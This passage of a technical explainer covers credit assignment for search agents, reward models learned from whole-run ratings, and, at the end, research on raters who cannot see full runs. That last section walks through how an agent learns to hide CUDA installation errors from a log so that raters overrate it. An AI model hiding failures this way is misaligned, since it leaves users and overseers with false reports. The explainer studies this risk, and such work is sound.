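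The customs tip gives the better answer, but a training method that counts only later rewards will credit the repetition with 0.5 and the tip with 0.2, and so will teach the assistant to repeat itself. Cao and colleagues prove that their division leaves the best policy unchanged. That is true for total rewards, but it doesn't prevent this error in a method that counts only later ones. Their method can leave part of the score at the end of the answer, and in this example the problem disappears if more than 60% is left there. Chan and colleagues' shares have the same weakness, since they also depend on the finished text.

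*Potential-based shaping* avoids this. The developer keeps the original reward and adds a bonus for each step, equal to the change in a *potential*, Φ, which may depend only on what has happened so far:

bonus = Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

From any point in the run, the remaining bonuses add up to the final potential minus the current one. The current potential is fixed before the agent chooses its next action, so if the final potential is the same for every run (usually zero), the bonuses change the value of every option by the same amount and the best option stays the best. Lin and colleagues prove the general version, in which the value of each action may change by any amount that depends only on the current situation. The telescoping predictions also satisfy this condition, as long as each prediction uses only the steps taken so far.

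### Measuring what each search found

Wang and colleagues' method, *Evidence-based Credit Assignment* (ECA), measures how much each search helps the agent reach the reference answer. Its potential is the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of that answer when it sees only the question and the documents retrieved so far:

Φ(D) = (1/L) × Σ log P(next token of the reference answer | question, D, earlier tokens of the answer)

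*D* is the set of documents and *L* is the number of tokens in the reference answer. A potential of −8 means a typical probability of 0.03% per token, and −4 means 1.8%. The calculation uses a frozen copy of the agent's own model and is needed only during training.

Earlier methods calculated a similar probability from the whole record of the run, including the agent's reasoning. An agent could raise its credit by mentioning likely answers there, without finding anything. In ECA, rewording the reasoning or the query doesn't affect the credit unless it changes which documents are retrieved.

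A search may help only by making a later search possible, so its credit also includes the progress after it. The agent can search up to three times. *ECA-Horizon* takes the potential after the third search, subtracts the potential just before the search being credited, and divides by 6 to keep the numbers small. *ECA-Step* first limits each search's change to between −2 and +2 so that one extreme value can't dominate, then adds up the changes and divides by 6.

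Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a run whose potential goes from −8 to −4, then to −7, where it stays. The changes are +4, −3 and 0.

| Search | Change in potential | ECA-Horizon | ECA-Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | (−7 + 8) / 6 = 0.17 | (2 − 2 + 0) / 6 = 0 |
| 2 | −3 | (−7 + 4) / 6 = −0.50 | (−2 + 0) / 6 = −0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ECA-Step gives no credit to the first search, although that search found the best evidence in the run. The limit can also cause ECA-Step to give too much credit. If the changes are +2, +2 and −4, the run ends where it began, and ECA-Horizon gives the first search zero. ECA-Step gives it 0.33, because the limit halves the loss but doesn't change the gains.

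Counting later progress could let an agent repeat a query and collect credit for the useful search that follows. ECA prevents this with a *novelty gate*. A search that returns only documents the agent has already seen can get negative credit but not positive credit. The gate compares document numbers, so it treats a page as new even if it repeats an old one almost word for word.

Finally, the method splits each question's eight runs at random into two halves and standardizes the credits in each half using the mean and standard deviation of the other. It limits the result to between −2 and +2, multiplies it by 0.1, and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage of the search query and the reasoning just before it, but not to that of the final answer.

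The bonus is therefore at most 0.2. In the group with two right answers out of eight, it raises the advantage of an excellent search in a failed run from −0.54 to −0.34 at best, so training still discourages that search, but less strongly. ECA matters most when every run fails, because the GRPO advantage is then zero and the bonus is the only signal.

### Why ECA changes the goal

ECA-Horizon's credits telescope, but they can still skew training because the final potential differs between runs. An agent that ends with better documents gets a larger bonus even if its answer is wrong.

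A developer could restore the guarantee by subtracting the final potential when the agent answers. But then the total bonus from a given search onward would depend only on the documents the agent had before that search, so on average the bonus couldn't teach the agent to prefer one query over another. ECA adds a new goal, which is to find documents that make the reference answer likely, and this is why it can learn from groups in which every run failed.

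The other parts of the method move it further from the guarantee. ECA-Step limits each change, so the sum no longer telescopes. Standardizing gives the same progress more credit on some questions than on others. A credit that is 0.17 above average becomes 0.67 if the other runs' standard deviation is 0.25, but 0.33 if it is 0.5. The limit of 2 cuts off large credits, and the novelty gate removes positive credits but keeps negative ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the result isn't potential-based shaping.

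The new goal is fairly safe when the reference answer is right, since an agent that finds documents pointing to that answer is usually doing what it should. The bonus is also small, which limits any harm. The goal is less suitable for questions that need several steps, because a document that only names Cape Verde may not make "central Atlantic Ocean" any likelier until the next search.

### What the extra credit achieved

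Wang and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and tested them on 51,713 questions from seven datasets. Each score is the percentage of answers that exactly matched a reference answer, averaged over the datasets. RLOO is another method that uses only the final reward.

| Training method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.75 | 29.93 |
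| GRPO | 37.19 | 37.82 |
| RLOO | 35.43 | 40.56 |
| ECA-Step | 38.05 | 41.65 |
| ECA-Horizon | 38.22 | 42.62 |

ECA-Horizon beat GRPO on average by 1.03 points on the smaller model and 4.80 on the larger one. The 4.80-point lead partly reflects a weak result for GRPO, since RLOO, which doesn't credit individual searches, beat it by 2.74 points. The average also weights all datasets equally, including one with only 125 questions. ECA-Horizon's 8-point lead over GRPO on that dataset amounts to ten questions but adds more than a point to the 4.80. The results table gives no range across repeated training runs, so the 1-point gain on the smaller model could be chance.

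The effect on the agents' behavior is clearer. The smaller model repeated a query in 42.4% of runs after GRPO training and in 24.8% after ECA-Horizon training. The second rate is about the same as before any training. When asked about ISO 3166-2:CV, the GRPO agent sent the same query three times and answered "Cabo Verde". The ECA agent looked up where Cabo Verde is and got the location right.

The gains also depended on which words received the credit. When ECA-Step credited only the query, not the reasoning before it, the smaller model's score fell to 35.27, below GRPO. Spreading the first search's credit over the whole run gave 36.42. Both the query-only version and ECA-Horizon produced a signal in about 98% of the groups where every run had failed, so a signal alone was not enough to produce the gains.

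Comparing each run with the whole group instead of the other half lowered ECA-Step's score to 36.01. Wang and colleagues explain that if only one run in eight finds something useful, a large find and a modest one can get the same standardized credit of about 2.5, because a larger find also increases the standard deviation it is divided by. But ECA caps credit at 2, so both finds would get the same credit anyway, and the cap also makes all large finds equal when the groups are split. The reason for the 2-point difference is therefore unclear.

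### Credit for finding the right passages

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether credit has to go to the right search. They built 14,000 training questions from Wikipedia and recorded the smaller questions within each one and the passages that answer them. One question asks for the dynasty of the father of the king who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174, so the agent has to identify the king, then his father, then the dynasty.

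They compared three measures of progress:

- **Coverage** is the share of the smaller questions whose passages the agent has found.
- **Coverage with dependencies** counts a passage only once the agent has also found those for the earlier steps. If it has found the king and the dynasty but not the link to the father, coverage is 2/3, but coverage with dependencies is 1/3.
- **Answer match** checks whether any retrieved document contains the final answer.

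The researchers either added the total progress to the run's reward or credited each search for its own new progress, compared with the same search in other runs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and measured F1, which scores the word overlap between the answer and the reference.

| Measure of progress | Added to the run's reward | Credited to each search |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
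| Coverage with dependencies | 52.82 | 52.96 |

Training on the final answer alone gave a score of 51.25. The stricter measure made little difference when the agent received one total reward, but it lowered the score by 1.4 points when each search received its own credit. One possible reason is that the stricter measure credits the later search that completes the chain instead of the search that found the passage.

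In the most informative test, the researchers shuffled the credits among searches from different runs on the same question. The amounts stayed the same, but a search could receive credit that another had earned. With coverage, the score fell from 54.34 to 52.22, so about two-thirds of the improvement over final-answer training depended on crediting the right search. With answer match, shuffling lowered the score by 3.12 points to 50.39, which is worse than using no search credit.

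In Huang and colleagues' experiments, most of the coverage method's benefit came from groups where the final reward already differed between runs, which qualifies the emphasis on groups in which every run fails. The method lost 2.27 points when they credited searches only in groups with tied final scores, but 0.32 when they left those groups out. Their reward gives partial marks for partly correct answers, so ties may be rarer than with ECA's right-or-wrong reward.

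The credit mainly improved searching. On 1,200 separate questions, average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%. When the two agents had found the same share of the passages, the one trained with search credit didn't consistently answer better.

### Training the retriever on the agent's choices

A company can also use an agent's runs to improve the agent's search engine. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Navigation-Informed Embeddings*, do this without any reward, reference answer or rating. They assume that the last document an agent retrieves before answering is probably the one that answered the question. Training moves the search engine's representation of that document closer to its representation of the user's question. This resembles learning from clicks, except that the signal is the agent's decision to stop searching.

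Four people checked 1,000 of these last documents and judged, by majority, that 26% did not contain the right evidence. Training on all of them still raised the share of needed documents that appeared in the top 20 results, from 72.2% to 76.9% on 542 new questions.

The researchers then added the order of the earlier documents, assuming that later ones tend to be more useful, which raised the figure to 78.0%. For searches with at least four documents, the full method reached 55.4%, up from 46.7% before training. Shuffling the earlier documents lowered this to 52.2%, and choosing a random document as the last one lowered it to 47.1%. So both the stopping point and the order provide information that is useful for training.

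But the errors in this method are unlikely to be random. An agent that regularly stops too early will train the retriever to favor documents that look sufficient but aren't. Since the method never checks whether the answer was good, more runs would reinforce the mistake.

In *ITER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with 40,000 runs of a search agent and keep the 20,893 whose final answer matches the reference. They then use another language model to judge whether each document was useful, based on what the agent wrote after opening it. They train the retriever to rank useful documents highly for the search that led the agent to open them.

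The retriever also learns to rank a useful document lower in searches after the agent has read it. A document's value then depends on what the agent already knows, which an additive score for separate documents cannot represent. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, agents using this retriever answered 49.2% correctly, compared with 43.5% when training left out the documents already read. On an easier benchmark, leaving them out made almost no difference.

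### When approval is the only signal

Most of these methods need more than approval:

| Method | What it needs | Can approval replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | A score for each of several answers | Yes, through a reward model |
| Chan and colleagues, Cao and colleagues | A reward model's score | Yes, but the shares go to words, not documents |
| ECA | A reference answer | Not directly |
| Huang and colleagues | A reference answer, and for coverage also marked passages | Not directly |
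| Shah and Ozgur | A record of where the agent stopped | Not needed, but approval has no effect |
| ITER | A reference answer and a model's judgment of each document | Partly, by keeping approved runs |

Even GRPO needs the reward model, because a user who asks one question won't rate eight answers to it.

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) uses only the final outcome to weight an agent's actions. It compares how likely the model finds each action before and after being told how the run ended, and gives more of the reward to actions that seem more likely in hindsight. On a set of simulated household tasks, this raised a small model's success rate by 5.5 percentage points over an earlier method that compares actions taken in the same situation. Because the weights multiply the reward, no action gets credit if every run has a reward of zero. The researchers say that the weights show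 relevance, not causal contribution.

A company could try using an approved answer as ECA's reference answer, though a thumbs-down would not provide one. This might work when the user corrects a single fact, such as the price of a parcel, but most approved answers are much longer. Suppose the price takes up 5 tokens of a 500-token answer, and the price list raises the log-probability of each of those tokens by 4. The average log-probability over the whole answer rises by only 0.04, so the potential mostly measures whether the documents predict the rest of the text. It would then measure reliance, as ContextCite does, whether or not the user cared about that text.

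Cao and colleagues' shares could help with this because they estimate how much each part of the answer adds to the rating. Deleting documents measures how much each part depends on a document. Multiplying these two measures for each part would avoid the mistake of multiplying the whole rating by reliance, which wrongly attributed the unwanted paragraphs about packing to the price list. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on human ratings. It would also require a reward model that can distinguish a right price from a wrong one and give sensible scores to answers with sentences blanked out.

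The company could also use predicted approval as the potential. After each search, the agent would draft an answer from the documents found so far, and the reward model would score the draft. The credits would add up to the final score minus the starting score, so they could be safe for training the agent. But when the price list and the forum thread contain the same price, whichever the agent reads first would get all the credit, so the company still wouldn't know which document to keep.

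If the company instead gave the agent a lasting bonus for documents that raise the predicted score, as ECA does for the reference answer, the agent would learn to look for whatever the reward model scores highly. With a reward model trained on the Search Arena votes, it could learn to find more pages to cite, even if none supported the answer. To detect this, the company could ask people to rate the drafts from a sample of runs and compare their ratings with the predicted scores. For a run with three searches, people would have to rate four drafts instead of one answer.

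## Reward models for tool-using agents: judging whole runs or single steps

A company that trains an agent on human ratings needs a reward model to score the many runs that nobody rates. An *outcome reward model* gives a whole run one score, while a *process reward model* scores each step, such as a search or a tool call. Labeling steps by hand is slow and expensive, so learning the step scores from ratings of whole runs is an attractive alternative.

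### What comparisons of whole runs leave open

Suppose people compare pairs of complete runs, their votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and a run's score is the sum of its step rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that unlimited votes then determine the total score of every possible run, up to a shared constant. The votes do not determine each step's reward.

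In a small version of the parcel example, the assistant takes two steps. It opens either the price list or the forum thread. After the price list, it converts the price or quotes it in euros. After the thread, it checks the thread's date or answers at once. Two sets of step rewards fit the votes equally well:

| Run | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Price list, convert | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
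| Price list, quote in euros | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Forum thread, check date | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Forum thread, answer at once | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Forum thread, convert (never rated) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

Both sets predict every vote between the first four runs. But the best plan under the second set is to read the forum thread and convert its price, which the first set scores below using the price list. More votes on the same four runs would not show which set is right, because no second step follows both first steps. Oosterhuis's four documents had the same problem, because no document appeared in both the top and the bottom half of the page.

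In this example, a step has the same reward wherever it occurs. Skalse and colleagues also let the reward depend on the situation before and after the step. Votes on whole runs then don't determine the rewards for steps that no run could reach, and they determine the rewards for reachable steps only up to potential-based shaping, which adds the change in a potential to each step's reward. The second set of rewards is the first set with a potential of −2 after the assistant opens the price list. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so it does no harm while the agent chooses among runs that people could have compared. The unreachable steps become a problem when the company adds a tool that lets the agent reach them.

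Rewards that a company infers from an expert's choices are even less certain. Suppose a search finds the right page half the time. Rewards of 1 for the right page and 0 for the wrong one average 0.5, but so do rewards of 10 and −9, so the expert would find searching equally attractive under either pair. If the search tool improves to 90%, the averages become 0.9 and 8.1. Skalse and colleagues proved that such rewards can take any value wherever the environment has changed. Comparisons of whole runs avoid this problem because people see which page the search found.

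If people compare fragments of runs of any length, including a single step against no step at all, their votes determine the reward of every possible step. This depends on people making errors at exactly the rate the formula specifies, because the votes of raters who never erred would show which fragment is better but not by how much. Comparing a step with no step is also an odd thing to ask of people, since a person can hardly say whether opening a price list is better than nothing without guessing what the assistant will do with it.

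### When whole-run scores are enough

A developer can fit step rewards so that they add up to the recorded totals, as in return decomposition. Some of these rewards may be wrong, but what matters most is whether they predict the totals of a newly trained agent's runs. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that they do if the data have good *coverage*, meaning that the old agent often did what the new agent does. They measure coverage with the largest value of this ratio over all situations and actions:

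C = how often the new agent takes an action in a situation / how often the old agent did

Suppose a run has 20 steps with two options each. The old agent chose at random, and the new one always takes the first option. If a situation is defined only by the step number, the new agent takes each of its actions twice as often as the old one did, so C is 2. The same ratio for complete runs is about a million, because the old agent produced the new agent's run on average once in 2²⁰ attempts.

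For totals between 0 and 1, the error in the new agent's predicted average score is at most on the order of:

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

*H* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of scored runs, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The amount of data needed therefore grows with H³ × C, not with the ratio of a million.

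Good coverage prevents errors that cancel out in the old runs from adding up in new ones. Suppose the old agent often reached the same situation by two routes and continued from there in two ways. If the predicted totals are right for all four combinations, both routes must have the same error and both continuations the opposite error, so new mixtures of them also get the right total. In the parcel example, the old agent never converted a price after reading the forum thread, so the ratio for that step is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

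Jia and colleagues proved a similar result for votes between runs. With votes, the error bound also grows exponentially with the range of the scores, because when one run wins nearly every vote, it is hard to tell how much better it is.

Language-model agents often lack this kind of coverage because their next step can depend on everything in their context, including all earlier steps. The full history is therefore part of the situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for models that write token by token, coverage of steps is essentially coverage of whole runs. In the example, C rises to about a million again. To avoid this, the developer needs a short description of the situation, such as "has the price but has not converted it", that captures everything relevant to the later steps and the score.

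A developer who can rerun the agent from any point can use the reruns to estimate its chance of success after each step, and base step rewards on those estimates. Suppose a safe route succeeds 90% of the time, while another always succeeds if the agent chooses correctly, which the current agent rarely does. Over three correct steps, the current agent's chance of success stays at 0.9 on the safe route and goes from 0.2 to 0.3 to 1 on the other. Rewarding each step with the chance itself gives totals of 2.7 and 1.5, which teaches the agent to take the safe route. Rewarding each step with the change in the chance gives 0.9 and 1, each minus the same chance of success at the start, so the better route earns more. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding the change (the *advantage*) always preserves the best policy if the developer measures it accurately, while rewarding the chance itself can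 make a worse policy score higher.

### The cost of having one score

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculated how much data is needed to train on a fixed set of old runs when each run has only one score. The number of runs needed for a given error in the total reward grows with H⁴, where *H* is the number of steps per run. With a score for every step, the established lower limit grows with H³. For 20-step runs, a single score therefore requires roughly 20 times as many runs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Their proof uses a case with two options per step and no uncertainty about what happens next, so the extra runs are needed entirely because many rewards are combined into one number. When people vote between runs instead, the number needed has the same leading dependence on *H*, apart from factors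 that depend on how people vote.

These results assume that step rewards add up, but some tasks, like opening a combination lock, succeed only if every step is right. With 20 steps and two options at each, random attempts succeed about once in a million tries, and nearly all failures look the same. Ren and Xie proved that no method can guarantee an expected success rate within one-eighth of the best possible using fewer than about 262,000 runs, and each additional step doubles that number.

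This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, even though each option's coverage ratio is only 2. We can turn the all-or-nothing score into a sum by recording whether the agent has made a mistake so far and giving the whole reward at the last step. But an agent that chooses at random reaches the last step without a mistake only once in about 524,000 runs, so its runs cover that situation very poorly. Human ratings probably fall somewhere between these cases, since a user may forgive a repeated search but not a wrong price.

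### How far back a rating reaches

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks when a run's outcome still carries enough information to judge an early step. Suppose an agent is either on or off track, each later step has a 5% chance of switching it from one to the other, and the run succeeds if the agent ends on track. A good early step puts the agent on track, and a bad one puts it off track. After 20 more steps, the chance of success is 12 percentage points higher if the early step was good than if it was bad. After 50, it is only half a point higher. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, you would need about 260 runs with each kind of early step in the first case and about 148,000 in the second.

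Emadi's general bound on the number of outcomes is:

n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (ηᵏ × Δ²)

Here *k* is the number of steps between the step and the outcome, Δ² measures how distinguishable a good and a bad step are immediately afterwards, and ε is the total error rate allowed. The factor η is the largest share of this difference that can survive one further step, which is 0.81 in the example. Solving for *k* gives the *critical horizon*:

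k ≈ ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, the limit is about 109 steps if η is 0.9, but only 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the data adds fewer than seven steps when η is 0.9 and fewer than two when it is 0.7. Repeated attempts from the same starting point help even less if they share earlier mistakes. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, 500 attempts provide about as much information as five independent ones.

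Emadi says that Jia and colleagues' result does not apply here because coverage worsens exponentially with the length of the run. The results are also compatible because Emadi wants to know whether one step was good, while Jia and colleagues want to predict the total. This second reason holds even in the on-track example, where coverage is good. A step that changes the success rate by half a point is very hard to judge, but misjudging it barely affects the prediction. The danger is that an agent may make many mistakes that are each too small to detect.

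| Result | How steps determine the score | What the developer wants | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Their rewards add up | Average score of a new agent | Grows as a power of the run's length if coverage is good |
| Ren and Xie, sums | Their rewards add up | A good policy | About *H* times as much as with step scores |
| Ren and Xie, all steps must succeed | One mistake ruins the run | A good policy | Can double with every step |
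| Emadi | The final situation decides | A verdict on one step | Grows exponentially with the distance from the outcome |

Emadi's work also suggests a compromise between rating every step and rating only the result. If each step blurs the signal equally, a few evenly spaced checks work best. For example, in a run of 64 steps with η = 0.81 and Δ² = 0.2, 10,000 rated runs make an outcome informative about the previous 36 steps, so the company needs at least one check, at step 32. With 1,000 rated runs, an outcome is informative about the previous 25 steps, so the company needs at least two checks. People could rate a draft or a plan at these points instead of judging all 64 steps.

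### Step labels in practice: ToolComp

In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of reward model on runs that use tools such as web search, a calculator and stock prices. They wrote 485 test questions with answers that people had checked. For training, Llama-3.1-8B attempted other questions one step at a time, and GPT-4o marked each step as right or wrong and corrected the wrong ones. The outcome model learned from 11,654 pairs of complete runs, one original and one corrected. The process model learned from 14,932 pairs of single steps.

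Each reward model then picked one of 30 runs as the best for every test question. With runs from the original Llama model, the process model's choice was correct 42.65% of the time and the outcome model's 23.89%. With runs from a version of Llama trained on the corrected examples, the process model reached 60.25%, about 11 percentage points more than the outcome model. Its lead was largest on questions that took 9 to 12 steps.

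But this result depends heavily on how the researchers turned step scores into a score for the run:

| Score given to the run | Correct choices, fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.25% |
| Average step score | 25.74% |
| Lowest step score | 23.68% |
| Product of step scores | 23.06% |

Scoring a run by its highest step score was the only method that beat the outcome model, and Nath and colleagues made this comparison on the same questions they used for the final test. They explain that the average and the lowest score penalize runs that recover from a mistake, while the product favors short runs. The highest-scoring step tended to come late in the run, so the process model may have done better partly because it gave high scores to promising endings, which is close to judging the outcome.

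The outcome model was also trained to prefer runs that GPT-4o had corrected over the originals, even though the originals could have correct answers too. It may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's writing, which wouldn't help it choose among 30 runs by Llama. The process model's examples had a similar flaw, but the two steps in each pair followed the same history, so they differed in fewer ways.

Showing the process model the tool's result as well as the step raised its accuracy from 55.43% to 60.25%, which makes sense because a reasonable search can return a useless page. Nath and colleagues trained the reward models without human step labels and did not use either one to train an agent. The experiment suggests that detailed labels from a stronger model can help select runs, but it doesn't show how much better human step labels would be than human ratings of whole runs.

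### Finding the step that caused a failure

A language model could replace human labelers by reading a failed run and naming the step at fault. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, using 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the responsible agent and step in each failure. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and are much weaker than current ones.

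The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Part of the difficulty is the definition. Zhang and colleagues call an error *decisive* if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and they choose the earliest such error. Read literally, their formal definition also corrects every later action, so the first mistake in a run counts as decisive even if it was harmless and a later one ruined the answer. It would be fairer to let the agent continue by itself after the correction, but the experts worked from written logs and could not do this.

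A judge with an accuracy of 14.2% puts 86% of the blame on the wrong steps. In a run of ten steps, dividing the blame equally would put 10% on the right one, so such a judge is only slightly better than no judge. A judge that repeatedly makes the same mistake, such as blaming the last search when the first query was badly worded, would teach the agent to change the wrong thing.

In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report better results from an agent that diagnoses its own runs. They ranked the steps of each failed run by how much blame each step received, then checked where the decisive error ranked. The score is 1 if the decisive error always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. The agent scored 0.494, compared with 0.266 for a random order. However, another language model had marked the decisive errors, so the score measures agreement between models, not agreement with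 human experts or with reruns.

### Training on uncertain diagnoses

Zhu and colleagues use these diagnoses as training targets. GPT-5.6 Sol first diagnoses a set of runs, giving each error's type, its step and an exact quotation from that step. As one of several protections against mistaken diagnoses, a program discards reports whose quotation doesn't match the step's text. The agent learns from the remaining reports to write similar ones about its own runs.

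The system then estimates a weight for each type of error by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task. Types associated with failure get a positive weight, and the rest get zero. A run's total penalty depends on how often errors with positive weights occur, and the system divides it among the steps where they occurred. If a run has one error with a weight of 1 and another with a weight of 0.5, the first error's step receives two-thirds of the penalty. A cap keeps the penalty smaller than the difference in reward between success and failure. Training doesn't reward the agent for the reports themselves, because the agent could then learn to report fewer errors.

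On simulated household tasks, 95% of the groups of runs gave the agent something to learn from, compared with 41% under GRPO, which provides no training signal when all runs in a group have the same result. The agent succeeded 10.4 percentage points more often than one trained from the same starting model with an earlier step-credit method. On search questions, however, it scored 43.8%, below the 45.7% that the same starting model reached with GRPO and the 46.5% it reached with the earlier method. Diagnosing errors seems to have helped with long tasks but not with short searches.

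The agent can see whether a run succeeded when it writes the report, so it may look harder for errors in failed runs. An error type could then get a large penalty because the agent reports it whenever it sees a failure, and the quotation check cannot fix this. Basing penalties on human approval would add another problem. Miroyan and colleagues found that irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes, so such a system might not penalize them.

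*CANTANTE* (Zehle, 2026) uses a language model to divide a score among agents instead of steps. The system runs the same task with several combinations of prompts. The language model compares the runs and gives each agent a credit between −1 and 1, which the system uses to improve that agent's prompt. This raised accuracy to 41.9% on programming problems, compared with 23.0% for the best competing method, and to 82.3% on school mathematics, compared with 69.8%. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, it scored 11.9%, below the best competitor's 14.2%. These figures are averages over three repetitions, and some varied widely between repetitions.

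In each round, every prompt for one agent appears with only one prompt for each of the others, so the scores can't separate the agents' contributions. The credits therefore depend on the language model's reading of what each agent wrote. The improved accuracy shows that this reading can be useful, but it doesn't show that each agent's credit is correct.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits

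Step rewards learned from whole-run ratings are reasonably safe for comparing complete runs, as long as the data cover the combinations of steps in the new runs, but they are not safe for judging single steps. In the parcel example, the second set of rewards gives 0 for opening the price list and 1 for opening the forum thread. A company that took these numbers as the steps' values would stop using price lists. An agent that dropped the lower-scoring option after one step would also reject the price list and miss the best of the four rated runs.

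A designer who cannot collect more ratings can plan for every reward that fits them. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call these rewards the *feasible set*. Most methods choose one member of the set arbitrarily and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the decision whose loss is smallest in the worst case:

best decision = the x that minimizes [max over feasible r of loss(r, x)]

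They call the remaining loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for that use. It is zero for the four rated runs in the parcel example because all feasible rewards give the same totals.

The company may also want to compare the untested run, which converts the forum's price, with the best rated run, which converts the price list's. If every step's reward is between 0 and 3 on the table's scale, the totals are consistent with any reward from 0 to 2 for opening the price list and from 0 to 1 for opening the thread. Both runs end with the same conversion, so the untested run's total minus the best rated run's is the thread's reward minus the price list's, which could be anywhere from −2 to 1.

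The midpoint, −0.5, is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, at most 1.5. A company that happened to learn the second set of rewards would estimate +1 and could be wrong by 3. If the company has to choose one of the two runs, the price list is safer because choosing it loses at most 1 point, while choosing the untested run could lose 2.

Planning this way favors what the company has already tried, so it can also keep an agent from discovering something better. Another rating would be most valuable where the existing ratings are uninformative. Here, enough votes on the untested run would fully determine the difference.

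Lazzati and Metelli's guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the feasible set. Users may value a converted price only when it comes from a reliable source, in which case a run's total reward isn't the sum of fixed step rewards. Votes on the four original runs can't show this, because any four totals can be matched by some set of additive step rewards, and the same is true after adding the fifth run. The company would need a sixth run, in which the assistant reads the forum thread and quotes its price in euros. If the rewards are additive, this run must score exactly 1 point less than the one that converts the price.

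## Raters who cannot see the whole run

The theorems about votes between runs assume that people see everything that happened in the runs they compare. Someone who rates an assistant's work usually sees the final answer and perhaps some links, but not the tool results or failed attempts behind it, so the rating depends on what the person believes happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what an AI system learns when it is trained on such ratings.

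### A log with a missing error

In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The rater sees only a log. The agent can add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log, so a failed CUDA installation looks as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

A run's *return* is its total value to the user. Installing the drivers adds 1, installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. We assume that hiding a failure subtracts another 1, because the user would want to know about it.

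The rater's beliefs form a *belief matrix*, B. It has a row for each log the rater might see and a column for each possible run, and each entry is the probability that the rater gives to that run after seeing that log. Suppose the rater thinks that a log with no mention of CUDA is equally likely to come from an agent that stopped and from one that hid a failure. This is the part of the matrix for runs that begin with the drivers, with the true returns added below:

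| Log after the drivers | Stopped | Hid a failure | Showed a failure | Succeeded, errors shown | Succeeded, errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of CUDA | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CUDA error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CUDA installed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **True return** | 1 | −5 | −4 | 11 | 11 |

If G lists the true returns, BG lists the return that the rater expects for each log, which is −2, −4 and 11 here. Lang and colleagues assume that votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula with these expected returns as the scores. Leaving out a constant for how consistently the rater chooses, this gives:

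P(log 1 beats log 2) = σ(BG(log 1) − BG(log 2))

Standard training treats the votes as if the rater had seen the whole run, so it learns each run's apparent return instead of its true one. A hidden failure appears to be worth −2 and an admitted failure −4, although the hidden one is really worth −5. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's options look like this:

| Agent's plan | True average return | Apparent average return |
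|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, however many votes the company collects. A more suspicious rater would help only if they believed that more than five in six logs without CUDA hide a failure.

The error arises because the rater is wrong about how the agent behaves. If the rater knew that this agent always hid its errors, they would value a log with no mention of CUDA at −5, and their estimate of the plan's return would fall to its true value of 3. Lang and colleagues show that a perfectly rational rater who knew the agent's exact policy would always get the average right, but they call this case unrealistic. Training also keeps changing the policy, so the rater would have to keep relearning it.

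### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A second example shows that suspicion can also cause harm. The agent installs Python, which adds 1 to its return, and can then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Success adds 5 and failure subtracts 1. A failed attempt always leaves an error in the log, but a successful one leaves no message unless the agent has turned on detailed logging. In that case, the log fills with text the user doesn't want, which subtracts 1. If the installation has a 50% chance of success, trying it without detailed logging has the highest average return, 3, compared with 2.5 with detailed logging and 1 for stopping after Python.

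If the rater sees no NumPy message in the log and puts the chance of success at only 10%, they value the log at 1.5. The quiet installation then has an apparent return of 0.75, and training leads the agent to choose detailed logging. But if the rater puts the chance of success at 90%, they value the same log at 5.5. Training then teaches the agent to stop after installing Python, because the rater will probably assume that it installed NumPy too.

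Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by how far a run's apparent return is from its true return. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the apparent return is too high, or zero if it isn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which it is too low, or zero. Both definitions compare a policy with a reference policy, such as the one that is truly best:

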